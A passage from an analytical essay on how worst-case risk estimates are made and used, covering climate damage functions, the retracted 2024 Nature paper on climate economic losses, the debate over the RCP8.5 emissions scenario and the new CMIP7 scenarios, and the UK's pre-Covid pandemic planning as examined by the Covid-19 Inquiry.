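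The average temperature these projections use for 2100 is 14 standard deviations above the historical mean, and Neal and colleagues say the linear relationship behind the projections almost certainly doesn't hold that far out. The data cover 169 countries from 1962 to 2022, but every country has the same global average temperature in a given year, so they contain at most 61 values of it. An oil shock or financial crisis in an unusually warm year could therefore distort the estimate. The results held up when Neal and colleagues allowed for El Niño and carbon dioxide levels. But to measure uncertainty, they resampled countries as if each were independent, which probably makes their ranges too narrow.

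### The withdrawn *Nature* paper

The second model in the table comes from *The economic commitment of climate change*, which Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research published in *Nature* in April 2024. They used data from regions within countries, an average of about 20 per country, to estimate how temperature and rainfall affect growth over several years. They projected that world income would be 19% lower by mid-century than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year by 2049, and that output would be 62% lower by 2100. According to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that tracks withdrawn research, readers accessed the paper more than 300,000 times.

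Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang checked the result by removing one country at a time. The Daily Herald reported that removing any country except Uzbekistan made only a slight difference. The data showed Uzbek output collapsing by 90% in 2000 and recovering a decade later. The Daily Climate's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast* reports that they found removing Uzbekistan cut the projected loss from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050. The Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) attributes the error to the use of the wrong exchange rate to convert the figures for 1995 to 1999, which made them inconsistent with later data.

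Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, found a second problem. Kotz and colleagues had treated regions as independent sources of evidence, but regions in the same country tend to boom and slump together. After removing the effects that the model explained, Schötz measured an average correlation of 0.65 between them. For estimating an average, 20 regions with that correlation provide about as much information as one and a half independent ones. When he accounted for this correlation, the results were no longer statistically significant. In the original paper, the damage from high and low emissions became distinguishable in 2049, but after the correction it was still indistinguishable in 2100.

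Kotz and colleagues accepted most of the criticism. They corrected the Uzbek data, removed some doubtful observations, adjusted the model and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 km apart. Their revised estimate of the mid-century loss was 17%, and its likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction, and the researchers retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. In the Potsdam Institute's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they took full responsibility and said they would submit a new version.

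Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not solved the problem he had raised. Kotz and colleagues had found very little correlation beyond 500 km, but he had measured an average correlation of 0.66 between regions of the same country more than 1,000 km apart. Both findings can be true, because most distant pairs of regions lie in different countries. If so, a cut-off based on distance misses important correlations within large countries such as Russia and China.

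The withdrawal shows that a larger estimate isn't necessarily a more careful one. It doesn't vindicate low estimates such as DICE's, because the errors are unrelated to the damage that DICE omits. The critics could find the mistakes because Kotz and colleagues had published their data and code, which supports Cowen's argument for written models. But the paper had already passed peer review, and central banks had used its results.

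### A survey of 68 climate scientists

Two months after the retraction, a University of Exeter team published *Recalibrating Climate Risk* with Carbon Tracker, a think tank that campaigns for financial markets to take climate change into account. The team consulted 68 climate scientists in 12 countries through a survey and workshops. The scientists strongly agreed that current damage functions understate the risk. They expected extremes to do much more harm than changes in the average, and failures in one sector to spread to others.

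According to Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary in an online library of sustainable finance research, damage functions informed by these judgements gave losses of 43% to 88% of output at 3 to 4 °C of warming. For central banks' scenarios, the Exeter team recommended a range of 44% to 88% at 3 °C. These figures come from the team's calibrated curves, which combine several possible shapes, rather than from a tally of the scientists' direct answers.

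The survey is good evidence that many climate scientists distrust the models, but weaker evidence that the loss would be 44% or more. Climate scientists know how heat, ice and rainfall could change, but economists can better judge how trade, investment and governments would respond. The panel came from China, Australia and ten countries in Europe and North America. It had no members working in South Asia, Africa or Latin America, which include many of the poorer, hotter places where researchers expect the worst damage. The answers were anonymous, which may have encouraged frankness but prevents readers from comparing a scientist's estimate with their expertise. The Aurora Trust paid for the work, and Carbon Tracker had already published a report in 2023 arguing that pension funds underprice climate damage. These facts don't make the findings wrong, but they are reasons for another team to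 repeat the survey with economists included.

The survey also weakens the impression that experts agree about moderate warming. At 3 °C, where DICE-2023 and Weitzman's curve almost coincide, the Exeter range starts at 14 times their figure. Howard and Sterner (2017), in *Few and not so far between*, had already found a higher figure by collecting more published estimates and removing duplicates. Barrage and Nordhaus take a middle value from that work, 9% at 3 °C, which raises their social cost of carbon to $124. The size of Howard and Sterner's estimates depended greatly on how they treated speculative figures for warming above 4 °C.

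### How banks and pension funds use the figures

Many central banks use scenarios from the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a forum of central bankers and financial supervisors. The scenarios include estimates of lost output, which supervisors and commercial banks can use to test how loans and investments would fare. Altiorem's summary states that the NGFS raised its estimate of end-of-century damage at 3 °C from 7–14% to around 30% because of the Kotz paper. A mistake in the paper's Uzbek statistics therefore affected figures that regulators around the world relied on. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* notes that the NGFS had only just raised its estimate when critics cast doubt on the paper.

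Banks also need estimates for particular hazards, such as flood damage to mortgaged houses. *Damage Functions* (2026), from the research arm of the Spanish bank BBVA, advises banks to combine several damage functions because none covers every hazard, but warns them not to count the same loss twice.

Pension funds often rely on tools from outside providers. Faith Ward, chief responsible investment officer at Brunel Pension Partnership, complained in a statement published by the University of Exeter that these tools estimate damage "in fractions of a percent". A trustee who accepts such a figure has little reason to change the fund's investments. The Exeter team advises funds to test their investments against shocks that hit many sectors at once, because spreading money across companies gives little protection if most of them suffer together. It advises regulators to ensure the financial system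 could survive severe damage, and to worry less about pricing that damage precisely.

A bank can follow this advice without deciding which damage function is right, for example by checking whether it would survive if output fell by 10%, 30% or 50%.

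## Whether high-warming futures are studied too little or too much

Economists have to guess the damage above 3 °C of warming partly because few researchers have worked out what would happen to people in such a world. In August 2022, Kemp and colleagues wrote in *Climate Endgame* that the chance of climate change causing societal collapse or human extinction was "a dangerously underexplored topic". Two months later, three researchers replied that climate scientists already studied extreme futures a great deal. Many studies relied on RCP8.5, an emissions scenario in which the world burns far more coal in 2100 than it does today, and some presented it as the expected future. In April 2026, the scientists who design these scenarios dropped emissions that high from their main set because they no longer considered them plausible.

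### What "Climate Endgame" proposes

Kemp and colleagues define extreme climate change as warming of 3 °C or more by 2100, well above the limits governments have agreed on. The IPCC rates all five of its broad "reasons for concern", such as extreme weather and abrupt large-scale change, as high or very high risk between 2 and 3 °C. Above 3 °C, the effects become much more uncertain, and self-amplifying changes could make it impossible to hold warming at that level.

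Kemp and colleagues define catastrophe by deaths. They define a global catastrophic risk as the probability of losing a quarter of the world's population within a given period, along with severe disruption of critical systems such as food supply. They call a loss of 10% "decimation". They admit that these thresholds are partly arbitrary, and say they chose them because a 10% loss has a precedent and a 25% loss does not.

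Their case does not depend on warming of 6 °C or more. Moderate warming could help cause a war or an epidemic, or strain food, water and finance at the same time until failures spread between them, as failures spread between banks in 2007 and 2008. It could also create what they call a latent risk, which is damage that a society can manage in calm times but that would stop it from recovering after a nuclear war. They note that climate change contributed to the collapse of some earlier societies, but warn against applying this directly to a modern world that can ship food between continents.

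Some of the hazards are already fairly well measured. In the four regions that grow most of the world's maize, the chance of losing more than 10% of production in a given year rises from 7% at 2 °C of warming to 86% at 4 °C. About 30 million people now live in places with an average annual temperature above 29 °C, mainly in the Sahara and on the Gulf coast. With fairly high emissions and population growth, that number could reach about 2 billion by 2070. But we cannot work out from these figures how many people would die, because that depends on trade, migration and how governments respond.

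Kemp and colleagues want researchers to study those later steps. Their agenda covers the long-term behaviour of the Earth under extreme warming, the routes from warming to mass death, the fragility of societies, and "integrated catastrophe assessments" that combine climate change with other dangers. They suggest testing models that economists built to understand the 2008 financial crisis with standard catastrophic scenarios, which might show where a failed harvest would lead to food shortages or export bans. They also ask the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change, which none of its 14 special reports had covered.

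The article does not estimate how likely a catastrophe is. It makes a good case that the mechanisms are possible, but its claim that researchers have neglected them needs separate evidence.

### Counting temperatures in IPCC reports

Much of that evidence comes from counting words. *Betting on the best case* (Jehn, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) counted every temperature written in the form "3 °C" in the IPCC's main reports of 2013 and 2014 and its special reports of 2018 and 2019. It compared the counts with probabilities that Weitzman and Gernot Wagner published in their book *Climate Shock* for carbon dioxide concentrations of 550 and 700 parts per million.

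| Warming | Probability at 700 parts per million | Share of temperature mentions |
|---|---|---|
| 3 °C or more | about two-thirds | just over 10% |
| 6 °C or more | 10% | less than 1% |

More than half of the mentions were of 1.5 °C, partly because governments had asked the IPCC for a report on that temperature. But 1.5 °C was still over-represented when Jehn and colleagues left that report out.

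The few mentions of very high temperatures were often not about future global warming. Jehn and colleagues checked every mention between 5 and 10 °C and found that the share referring to a change in global temperature ranged from none at 10 °C to 57% at 7 °C. Most of the mentions that did refer to global temperature change concerned warming since the last ice age or possible values of climate sensitivity. One report mentioned 8 °C three times, but one mention was about local warming in the Arctic and another was about the best temperature for salmon.

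A later count, which Kemp and colleagues also cite, covered IPCC reports up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2 °C about equally often, but in the sixth, only 14% of mentions were above 2 °C.

These counts are weak evidence about the research itself, as opposed to how the IPCC writes about it. A sentence about the goals of the Paris Agreement counts towards 1.5 °C even if it reports no research. A study of RCP8.5 may name the scenario without mentioning "4 °C". Jehn and colleagues acknowledge that the number of mentions does not closely match the amount or quality of research. They found a similar pattern in two academic search engines, but the searches returned too many false matches to give reliable numbers.

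It is also unclear whether the amount of research on each level of warming should match its probability. Governments needed to know about 1.5 and 2 °C because they were choosing between those targets. But hotter outcomes do more harm, which is a reason to study them more than their probability alone suggests.

A review of research on climate and health is better evidence of neglect because it is based on what the papers discussed. According to Kemp and colleagues, only 189 of 2,143 papers, or 9%, had a dedicated discussion of more extreme health effects or of systemic risks such as famine, migration and conflict. Most of those papers date from before 2014, so the share may have changed.

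### An 18% chance of a very sensitive climate

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp and colleagues also cite the IPCC's 2021 report for an 18% probability that climate sensitivity exceeds 4.5 °C. That figure fits poorly with the IPCC's own ranges. Its "likely" range, which holds at least 66% of the probability, is 2.5 to 4 °C. If the rest is split evenly between the two ends, at most 17% lies above 4 °C and less above 4.5 °C. The IPCC's "very likely" range of 2 to 5 °C leaves about 5% above 5 °C. Interpolating between these two points gives about 9% above 4.5 °C, half the figure that Kemp and colleagues give.

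The IPCC's wording does not strictly rule out 18%, because the probability outside its range could lie mostly at the hot end, but the number may come from elsewhere. BloombergQuint's *Why Alarm Over Climate Change Is Not Alarmism*, a commentary by Weitzman's co-author on *Climate Shock*, describes a newer assessment that lowered the top of the range from 4.5 to 3.9 °C. Under some other assumptions in that assessment, the top returned to 4.5 °C. If a two-thirds range ends at 4.5 °C, roughly 17% of the probability lies above it. The 18% would then be a defensible pessimistic case, but not the IPCC's central view.

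In the earlier word count, Jehn and colleagues, who included Kemp, used a lower probability for nearly the same outcome. They gave a 10% chance of 6 °C of warming at 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, close to what the IPCC's ranges imply. Long-run warming equals climate sensitivity times the number of doublings of carbon dioxide, and going from 280 to 700 parts per million is 1.32 doublings, so 6 °C of warming requires a climate sensitivity of about 4.5 °C.

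A 9% chance is still high enough to justify studying something so dangerous. But anyone who multiplies an estimate of damage by 18% instead will get an expected loss from this part of the tail about twice as large as the IPCC's ranges support.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

In 2011, scientists published four greenhouse gas pathways for climate modellers to share. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the extra heating of the planet in 2100, which is 8.5 watts per square metre. In this scenario, annual carbon dioxide emissions roughly triple over the century and coal use rises fivefold. McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026), in *Factcheck*, explain that this was less far-fetched when the scenario came out, because global emissions had grown by 30% in a decade and coal use by nearly 50%. Even then, its emissions were at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without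 climate policy.

Climate modellers had little reason to care where RCP8.5 stood in that range. As Gavin Schmidt explains on RealClimate, they mainly need a low, a middle and a high scenario, and a climate model responds only to the emissions, whatever economic assumptions produced them. But researchers then used the modellers' results to project floods, crop failures and deaths, and some described RCP8.5 as "business as usual". *On the death of RCP8.5* (Hausfather, Peters and Forster, 2026) attributes this partly to poor communication between the energy modellers who built the scenario and the climate scientists who used it. Unlike readers of the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range, readers who believed this label overestimated the danger, because they mistook a worst case for a forecast.

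Objections grew from 2017, when Justin Ritchie and Hadi Dowlatabadi argued that such a return to coal was exceptionally unlikely. In 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters asked researchers in *Nature* to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. Over the past decade, emissions have been closer to RCP4.5, one of the two middle pathways.

Kemp and colleagues acknowledged that cheap renewable energy and climate policy might keep the world off RCP8.5, but defended its relevance. They noted that it was the closest match to cumulative emissions so far, and that faster economic growth could make it 35% more likely. Neither point is strong. The pathways started out close together, so past emissions do little to distinguish them. An increase of 35% means little unless we know the original probability, since it would raise a probability of 1%, for example, to only 1.35%.

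Matthew Burgess, Justin Ritchie and Roger Pielke Jr. replied to Kemp and colleagues in a letter, *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022). They agreed that researchers should study catastrophic scenarios explicitly, but argued that scientific and public debate already prioritised them, and that exaggerating the likelihood of calamity had done harm in the past. Pielke repeated the complaint that research and official assessments emphasise extreme scenarios in *Are we focusing too little on a climate apocalypse?* The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, quoted a count of about 20 new studies a day using RCP8.5 in early 2020, and about 30 a day using RCP8.5 or its successor, SSP5-8.5, in 2026.

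Kemp, Xu and colleagues replied that how often an IPCC report uses high-emissions scenarios is a poor measure of how well scientists have assessed catastrophe.

### Why both complaints can be true

If a researcher puts RCP8.5 temperatures into a crop model and finds that wheat yields in some region would fall by 30%, Burgess and his co-authors could fairly count this as another study of an extreme scenario. But if the researcher stops at the yield, the study does not show whether the region could import food, whether its neighbours would ban exports, or whether people would starve. Kemp and colleagues could fairly say that it leaves the catastrophe unexamined. More studies that stop at yields would strengthen Burgess's complaint without addressing Kemp's.

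The two sides are also partly discussing different temperatures. In its 2013 report, the IPCC projected about 4.3 °C of warming late in the century under RCP8.5. *Climate Endgame* sets its threshold at 3 °C, close to the central estimate for 2100 if governments keep their present policies. Even people who doubt RCP8.5 therefore have reason to want more research on 3 °C of warming. A study that compares only RCP8.5 with a very low scenario can miss that outcome.

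Critics are right to object where researchers presented RCP8.5 as the expected future, because readers then overestimated the likely damage. The objection is weaker as an argument that researchers know enough about catastrophe. Kemp and colleagues make a stronger case that they don't, although neither their word counts nor the old health review measures how large the gap is today.

### The scenarios that replaced it

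The new scenarios come from ScenarioMIP, part of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which modelling centres around the world run the same experiments to compare results. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) set out seven scenarios that will feed into the next IPCC assessment. They judged the emissions in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of the falling cost of renewable energy, the spread of climate policy and recent emissions trends. They also raised the bottom of the range because emissions have not fallen fast enough to keep warming below 1.5 °C throughout the century.

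ScenarioMIP released the final emissions data on 1 September 2026. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) ran the data through a simple climate model 841 times, varying the climate sensitivity and the response of the carbon cycle.

| Scenario | What happens | Net carbon dioxide emitted, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Median warming in 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
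| High | Governments roll back climate policies | 3,820 | 3.3 °C | 2.6 to 4.4 °C |
| High-to-low | High emissions until mid-century, then rapid cuts | 2,566 | 2.8 °C | 2.1 to 4.0 °C |
| Medium | Policies stay as they were in 2025 | 2,814 | 2.9 °C | 2.2 to 3.9 °C |
| Medium-to-low | Stronger cuts start after 2040 | 1,757 | 2.3 °C | 1.7 to 3.3 °C |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2 °C | 673 | 1.8 °C | 1.3 to 2.7 °C |
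| Low-to-negative | Late cuts, then very large carbon removal | 384 | 1.7 °C | 1.2 to 2.5 °C |
| Very low | Cuts as fast as the designers think plausible | 310 | 1.6 °C | 1.1 to 2.5 °C |

The results barely differ from those for the illustrative paths in the April design. For those paths, Hausfather and colleagues gave a median of 2.8 °C (range 2.1 to 3.7 °C) for the medium path and 3.3 °C (range 2.5 to 4.4 °C) for the high path. The full climate models may still produce different numbers.

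Hausfather also ran the top scenario from each earlier generation through the same model.

| Top scenario | IPCC report | Median warming in 2100 | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1FI | 2007 | 4.6 °C | 3.5 to 6.1 °C |
| RCP8.5 | 2013 | 4.9 °C | 3.7 to 6.5 °C |
| SSP5-8.5 | 2021 | 4.6 °C | 3.5 to 6.2 °C |
| High | next assessment | 3.3 °C | 2.6 to 4.4 °C |

The new high scenario is still pessimistic. In it, governments abandon climate policies, countries turn inwards and compete, and renewable energy gets cheaper more slowly. People burn more fossil fuel than the known reserves worth extracting today, but less than geologists think exists. Van Vuuren and colleagues state that this is not "business as usual" and that even the medium scenario is not the most likely future.

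They give no probabilities, because scientists disagree on the judgements that would require. They ask only that each scenario be plausible, which they define as having a non-negligible likelihood, and they accept that the world could end up outside the range.

### The political reaction

On 16 May 2026, President Trump posted that the United Nations' "TOP Climate Committee", presumably the IPCC, had admitted its projections were wrong. McSweeney and colleagues point out that the IPCC neither designed RCP8.5 nor decided to replace it, and that a scenario is not a forecast that can turn out wrong. Several newspapers and broadcasters repeated Trump's claim. According to Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, the editors of National Review accused activists, academics and politicians of using an outdated scenario to pursue an extreme agenda. The Competitive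 Enterprise Institute, in *RCP8.5*, blamed the scenario for misinforming costly regulations.

Critics were right that people had too often read RCP8.5 as business as usual, which Hausfather called "a reasonable criticism" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But some critics also condemned legitimate uses of the scenario. In May 2025, a White House executive order listed RCP8.5 among examples of misleading science, citing federal agencies' use of it to assess the effects of a "higher" warming scenario. High-end scenarios are meant for such assessments, which become misleading when an agency presents the results as likely.

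People also disagree about how much of the change reflects progress. Detlef van Vuuren, who led the new design, says RCP8.5 was never a likely outcome. Chris Smith, a co-author, says it was not implausible in 2010 and that the world has since made it implausible. Both can be right, since an outcome can be plausible without being likely. Hausfather and colleagues tried to estimate the progress by starting from the average warming in older scenarios without new climate policy, about 3.5 °C in 2100. On that basis, better policy and technology have lowered expected warming by about 0.7 °C, and the other 1 °C of the gap between RCP8.5 and the medium path was never likely. They stress that nobody can know what would have happened otherwise.

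### Emissions and the climate's response

Warming could be extreme if people emit far more than expected, or if the climate reacts more strongly than expected to those emissions. The retirement of RCP8.5 concerns only the amount people emit. We cannot determine how sensitive the climate is from evidence about solar panels and coal plants.

In the new scenarios, the upper end of warming this century depends more on how strongly the climate responds than on whether the world follows the medium or the high scenario. Median warming in 2100 is 0.4 °C higher in the high scenario than in the medium one. Within the medium scenario, warming is 1 °C higher at the 95th percentile of the climate's response than at the median. That brings it to 3.9 °C, well within the range for SSP5-8.5.

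On the medium path, Hausfather puts the chance of reaching 4 °C by 2100 at about 3%, slightly above the 2% for the illustrative version. By 2150 it rises to 25%, because the planet keeps warming as long as people emit carbon dioxide. On the high path, the chance of exceeding 4 °C by 2150 is about 60%, and of reaching 5 °C about 20%. Much of the new range's apparent safety therefore comes from ending the projections in 2100. ScenarioMIP has asked modelling centres to continue their runs to 2150 for this reason, and to run at least two scenarios to 2500.

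The new experiments will also include more of the uncertainty in the climate's response. In earlier rounds, every model received the same carbon dioxide concentrations, so if warming caused forests and soils to release more carbon in one model than in another, that difference could not affect the temperature. Most models will now receive emissions instead and calculate the concentrations from them. The change applies only to carbon dioxide, so extra methane from thawing permafrost still won't add to the warming in these runs.

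Hausfather's percentages, including the 3%, cover only effects that his simple model can represent. Kemp and colleagues mention simulations in which a type of low cloud breaks up at very high carbon dioxide concentrations, adding about 8 °C of warming. They call such effects largely speculative, and lower emissions make those concentrations harder to reach.

### Whether the lower ceiling hides a risk

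ScenarioMIP had a better reason for leaving out SSP5-8.5 than the IPCC had for leaving out faster ice flow in 2007. Researchers can model very high emissions, and ScenarioMIP has evidence against them, including a plateau in global coal use and more than $2 trillion a year invested in clean energy. Leaving out the scenario corrects the error of people who treated RCP8.5 as the expected future.

Whether it also cuts off the tail depends on how unlikely those emissions are. Suppose the world follows either the medium path or SSP5-8.5. The table uses Hausfather's estimate of a 3% chance of 4 °C on the medium path. The other inputs are rough estimates from lognormal curves fitted to his ranges. Those curves give SSP5-8.5 an 80% chance of passing 4 °C by 2100 and about a 32% chance of passing 5 °C.

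| Probability of SSP5-8.5 | Chance of 4 °C by 2100 | Chance of 5 °C by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 1% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 10% | 11% | 3% |

If SSP5-8.5 has a 1% chance, leaving it out barely changes the estimated chance of 4 °C of warming but removes most of the estimated chance of 5 °C. Someone deciding how to protect farmland can probably ignore the scenario, but someone estimating the chance of a global catastrophe can't, unless the scenario's true probability is well below 1%. ScenarioMIP has not given a probability, and "implausible" could cover a wide range of small numbers.

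The judgement of plausibility also assumes that climate change has no impacts, as Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge, and this assumption is least realistic in the hottest scenarios. ScenarioMIP asked the teams that built the scenarios to leave out the effects of climate change on the economy, farming and energy use. It had good reason to, because the models cover these effects only partially, and researchers who later use the scenarios to estimate them would otherwise count them twice. As a result, economies in the scenarios keep growing through 3 °C or more of warming without being damaged by it. Severe damage could reduce emissions by shrinking the economy, or raise them by undermining the cooperation and investment that clean energy needs.

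A scenario can still be useful after scientists stop believing in it as a forecast. RealClimate argues that high-end runs can help researchers find tipping points and learn what 3 or 4 °C of warming would do. Modelling centres ran SSP5-8.5 for the previous IPCC assessment, so researchers can still use those results to study a world of 4 or 5 °C, provided they do not present the scenario's date for reaching that warming as likely. However, some results need to be adapted to the new high scenario. For example, the IPCC's high-end sea-level storyline assumes very high emissions, so coastal planners will want to know how much of the rise remains under the new scenario.

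Researchers could avoid much of this dispute by organising studies around temperatures instead of emissions scenarios. A study of food supply at 4 °C of warming is relevant whether the world gets there through heavy coal use or through moderate emissions and a sensitive climate. The speed of warming would still matter, because farmers and cities have less time to adapt if 4 °C arrives in 2090 than in 2150.

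## Which pandemics the planners left out

British emergency planners usually wrote a single reasonable worst-case scenario for each danger, whereas climate researchers work with several emissions scenarios and argue about how high the top one should be. For pandemics, the planners chose influenza, and their scenario had more deaths than Covid-19 later caused. But their worst case for any other new disease, which would have included Covid-19, was only about 200 deaths.

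Heather Hallett's *Module 1 report* (2024) explains how the planners arrived at these figures. Hallett, a retired judge, chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, which can compel witnesses to give evidence. Her team obtained more than 200 witness statements for this first report.

### How one scenario came to stand for many

In 2019 the government's National Security Risk Assessment covered more than 130 risks, from floods to cyber attacks. The Royal Academy of Engineering's *Building resilience*, which grew out of a review the government commissioned in 2021, describes the method. The department responsible for each risk wrote a severe but plausible scenario. Officials estimated the chance of it happening within a year, scored its impact, and placed it on a five-by-five grid of likelihood and impact.

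In 2014 and 2016, officials left a scenario off the list if it had less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of happening within five years. In 2019, the cut-off was a 1 in 100,000 chance over one to two years. Both are roughly 1 in 100,000 a year. Each scenario on the list also had to represent the consequences of a whole group of similar risks.

Planners left out a coronavirus pandemic because they assumed that influenza could represent every pandemic. The likelihood threshold does not explain the omission, since even an event that happens once in 1,000 years is 100 times more likely than the cut-off. Two dangerous coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had appeared since 2002, and Jimmy Whitworth, an expert witness, told the Inquiry that a coronavirus pandemic had been a "reasonable bet" before 2020.

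Under the 2014 and 2016 rule, officials would still have kept the 200-death scenario but dropped a disease with a 1 in 150,000 chance of arriving in any year, even if it would kill half of Britain's 67 million people. That disease would cause about 220 deaths a year on average, more than the 200-death scenario would cause if it happened every year.

The impact scale also hid differences between extreme scenarios. In the 2020 National Risk Register, the public version of the assessment, the top level began at about 1,000 deaths. On deaths alone, a disaster that killed 1,100 people would score the same as one that killed 820,000.

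### 820,000 deaths or 200

The government's worst cases for infectious disease barely changed between 2014 and 2019.

| Assessment | Deaths from pandemic influenza | Deaths from any other emerging disease |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 750,000 | 200 |
| 2016 | 750,000 | 101 to 1,000 |
| 2019 | 820,000 | 200 |

Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, according to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*. That is less than a third of the 2019 planning figure for influenza, but more than 1,000 times the planning figure for other diseases.

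The comparison with influenza is not quite fair, because lockdowns and vaccines prevented many Covid deaths, whereas the influenza scenario assumed no countermeasures. But an uncontrolled Covid epidemic would probably also have stayed within the influenza figure, though the planners had allowed for that many deaths only from influenza. Hallett puts the share of infected people who died at 0.67% to 1.18%. If 80% of the population had caught the virus, roughly 360,000 to 630,000 people would have died, or more if hospitals had collapsed.

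The figure of 200 came from SARS, which killed 774 people worldwide in 2002 and 2003. In February 2013, the Advisory Committee on Dangerous Pathogens told the Department of Health that another emerging disease was likely, but that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact any further. The department nevertheless based the figure on SARS alone.

SARS was also unusually easy to stop. People without symptoms did not spread it widely, so health workers could find and isolate patients before they infected many others. Covid-19, by contrast, spread widely through people who felt well.

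The two scenarios also made opposite assumptions about the response. The 2019 assessment assumed that basic contact tracing would control an outbreak of an emerging disease, but that nobody would slow the spread of influenza at all. Neither scenario described a disease that could escape basic tracing but that a much larger effort might still hold back.

Between 2008 and 2019, officials repeatedly wrote in assessments that Britain had a national plan for SARS. Hallett asked the government for it and received only interim plans from individual health agencies. She was not satisfied that a national plan had ever existed.

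### Why planners accepted the deaths

Officials left countermeasures out of the influenza scenario because the effect of these measures would depend on the virus and was hard to predict. Leaving them out amounted to assuming that they would have no effect.

Britain's only pandemic plan was its 2011 influenza strategy. The Department of Health assumed that half the population would fall ill and that up to 2.5% of those people would die, or up to 837,500 people in a population of 67 million. It thought a new virus would almost certainly be impossible to contain. It wanted services to be able to cope with 210,000 to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks, perhaps half of them within three weeks, while healthy people carried on as normally as they could. Heather Hallett, who chairs the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, concludes that when officials called Britain well prepared, they meant it could manage deaths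 on this scale.

Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the Inquiry that this doctrine was a bigger mistake than preparing for the wrong virus. Hancock had reason to blame a strategy he had inherited, although he had been responsible for it for 18 months. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, "half" agreed. He believed officials had given too little thought to stopping a pandemic, but that they also needed a plan for when everything else had failed.

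In October 2013 the government's chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport, told the prime minister, David Cameron, that officials used the risk assessment fairly well to handle emergencies but unevenly to prevent them. He made the same point to officials twice in 2014.

Planners also failed to consider what the response to a pandemic might do. The British government's list of risks included a pandemic but not a lockdown. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury from 2010 to 2016, said nobody there had planned for the whole population staying at home for months, because nobody had thought of it as a possible policy until China did it in 2020. Between February and April that year, British output fell by 25%, partly because of the lockdown.

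### A testing system for a few hundred cases

Planners who do not expect to stop influenza have little reason to build mass testing for it. If they also expect basic tracing to contain every other new disease, a small system seems enough. Public Health England prepared for a few hundred cases of a dangerous emerging disease and never planned for mass testing or tracing. NHS England's four new centres for airborne diseases of this kind had eight beds in total.

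In February 2016, officials in an exercise called Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS with 50 confirmed cases and about 650 contacts. They discussed South Korea, which had quarantined about 17,000 people during its outbreak the year before. They agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing on South Korea's experience and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The department didn't assign the actions to anyone, and nobody completed the briefing or the comparison. It had also started to study quarantine in East Asia, but paused the work because staff had other priorities.

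Eight months later, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, a three-day rehearsal of an influenza pandemic. The scenario began in the pandemic's seventh week, so nobody could practise stopping the virus early. Its organisers concluded that Britain's plans could not cope with a severe pandemic.

In February 2017, three years before Covid-19, a committee of ministers asked for plans based on pandemics with different characteristics, and for work on more radical ways to control transmission. These requests covered part of the missing scenario, but the board that officials set up to carry out the work left both out of its programme. The board then did not meet for a year from November 2018.

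South Korea and Taiwan had expanded their testing and quarantine systems after MERS and SARS, and both found and isolated early Covid-19 cases quickly. Hallett concludes that Britain could and should have built such a system in advance. The comparison supports her conclusion but does not prove that the same measures would have worked as well in Britain. Taiwan, for example, also restricted travel early. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Test, trace and isolate (Module 7) Report*, published in November 2026, is about these systems and the measures Britain adopted later.

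### The planners' defence

Katharine Hammond ran the Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the office that compiled the risk assessments, from 2016 to 2020. She told the Inquiry that no government can plan for everything. Her office used the scenarios to work out what Britain would need in an emergency, and expected to adapt those preparations to whatever happened. She said that writing several pandemic scenarios would have taken too many resources, and that the office "did not realistically have the capacity".

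Specialists across the Western world also agreed with the planners that influenza was the greatest threat of a large health emergency, and Hallett accepts that it still is. Officials believed that a plan for influenza would work for other respiratory diseases, which they summed up as "ready for flu, ready for anything". Several government departments told the Inquiry that Covid-19 was a "black swan", an event that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

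Hallett rejects that last claim because SARS and MERS had made a coronavirus pandemic foreseeable. She also points out that the government abandoned its influenza strategy in 2020 rather than adapting it. The Royal Academy of Engineering had warned that different versions of a danger can require different responses, so planning for the worst one does not automatically cover the others. It recommended writing a range of scenarios for each risk and giving officials the resources to do so.

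Hammond's point about capacity gives some reason to doubt that recommendation, since three scenarios for each of 130 risks would mean 260 more to write, check and keep up to date. But it is a weak defence of this omission, which planners could have corrected by writing one more scenario. The government only needed to ask what would happen if a disease like SARS spread as easily as influenza, which did not require predicting Covid-19.

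The Royal Academy of Engineering also wanted officials to give likelihood less weight when they choose what to prepare for. It suggested a grid that compares impact with preparedness for any risk whose likelihood is not zero, which would draw attention to severe dangers for which Britain has no plan. But almost anything someone can describe has some chance of happening, so much would depend on who chooses the severe cases, as with other rules that don't use probabilities.

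Hallett agrees with two of her expert witnesses that nobody could reasonably have expected Britain to be fully prepared for an unknown disease on this scale, but she criticises the country for having hardly prepared for one at all.

### Whether worst cases had too much influence in 2020

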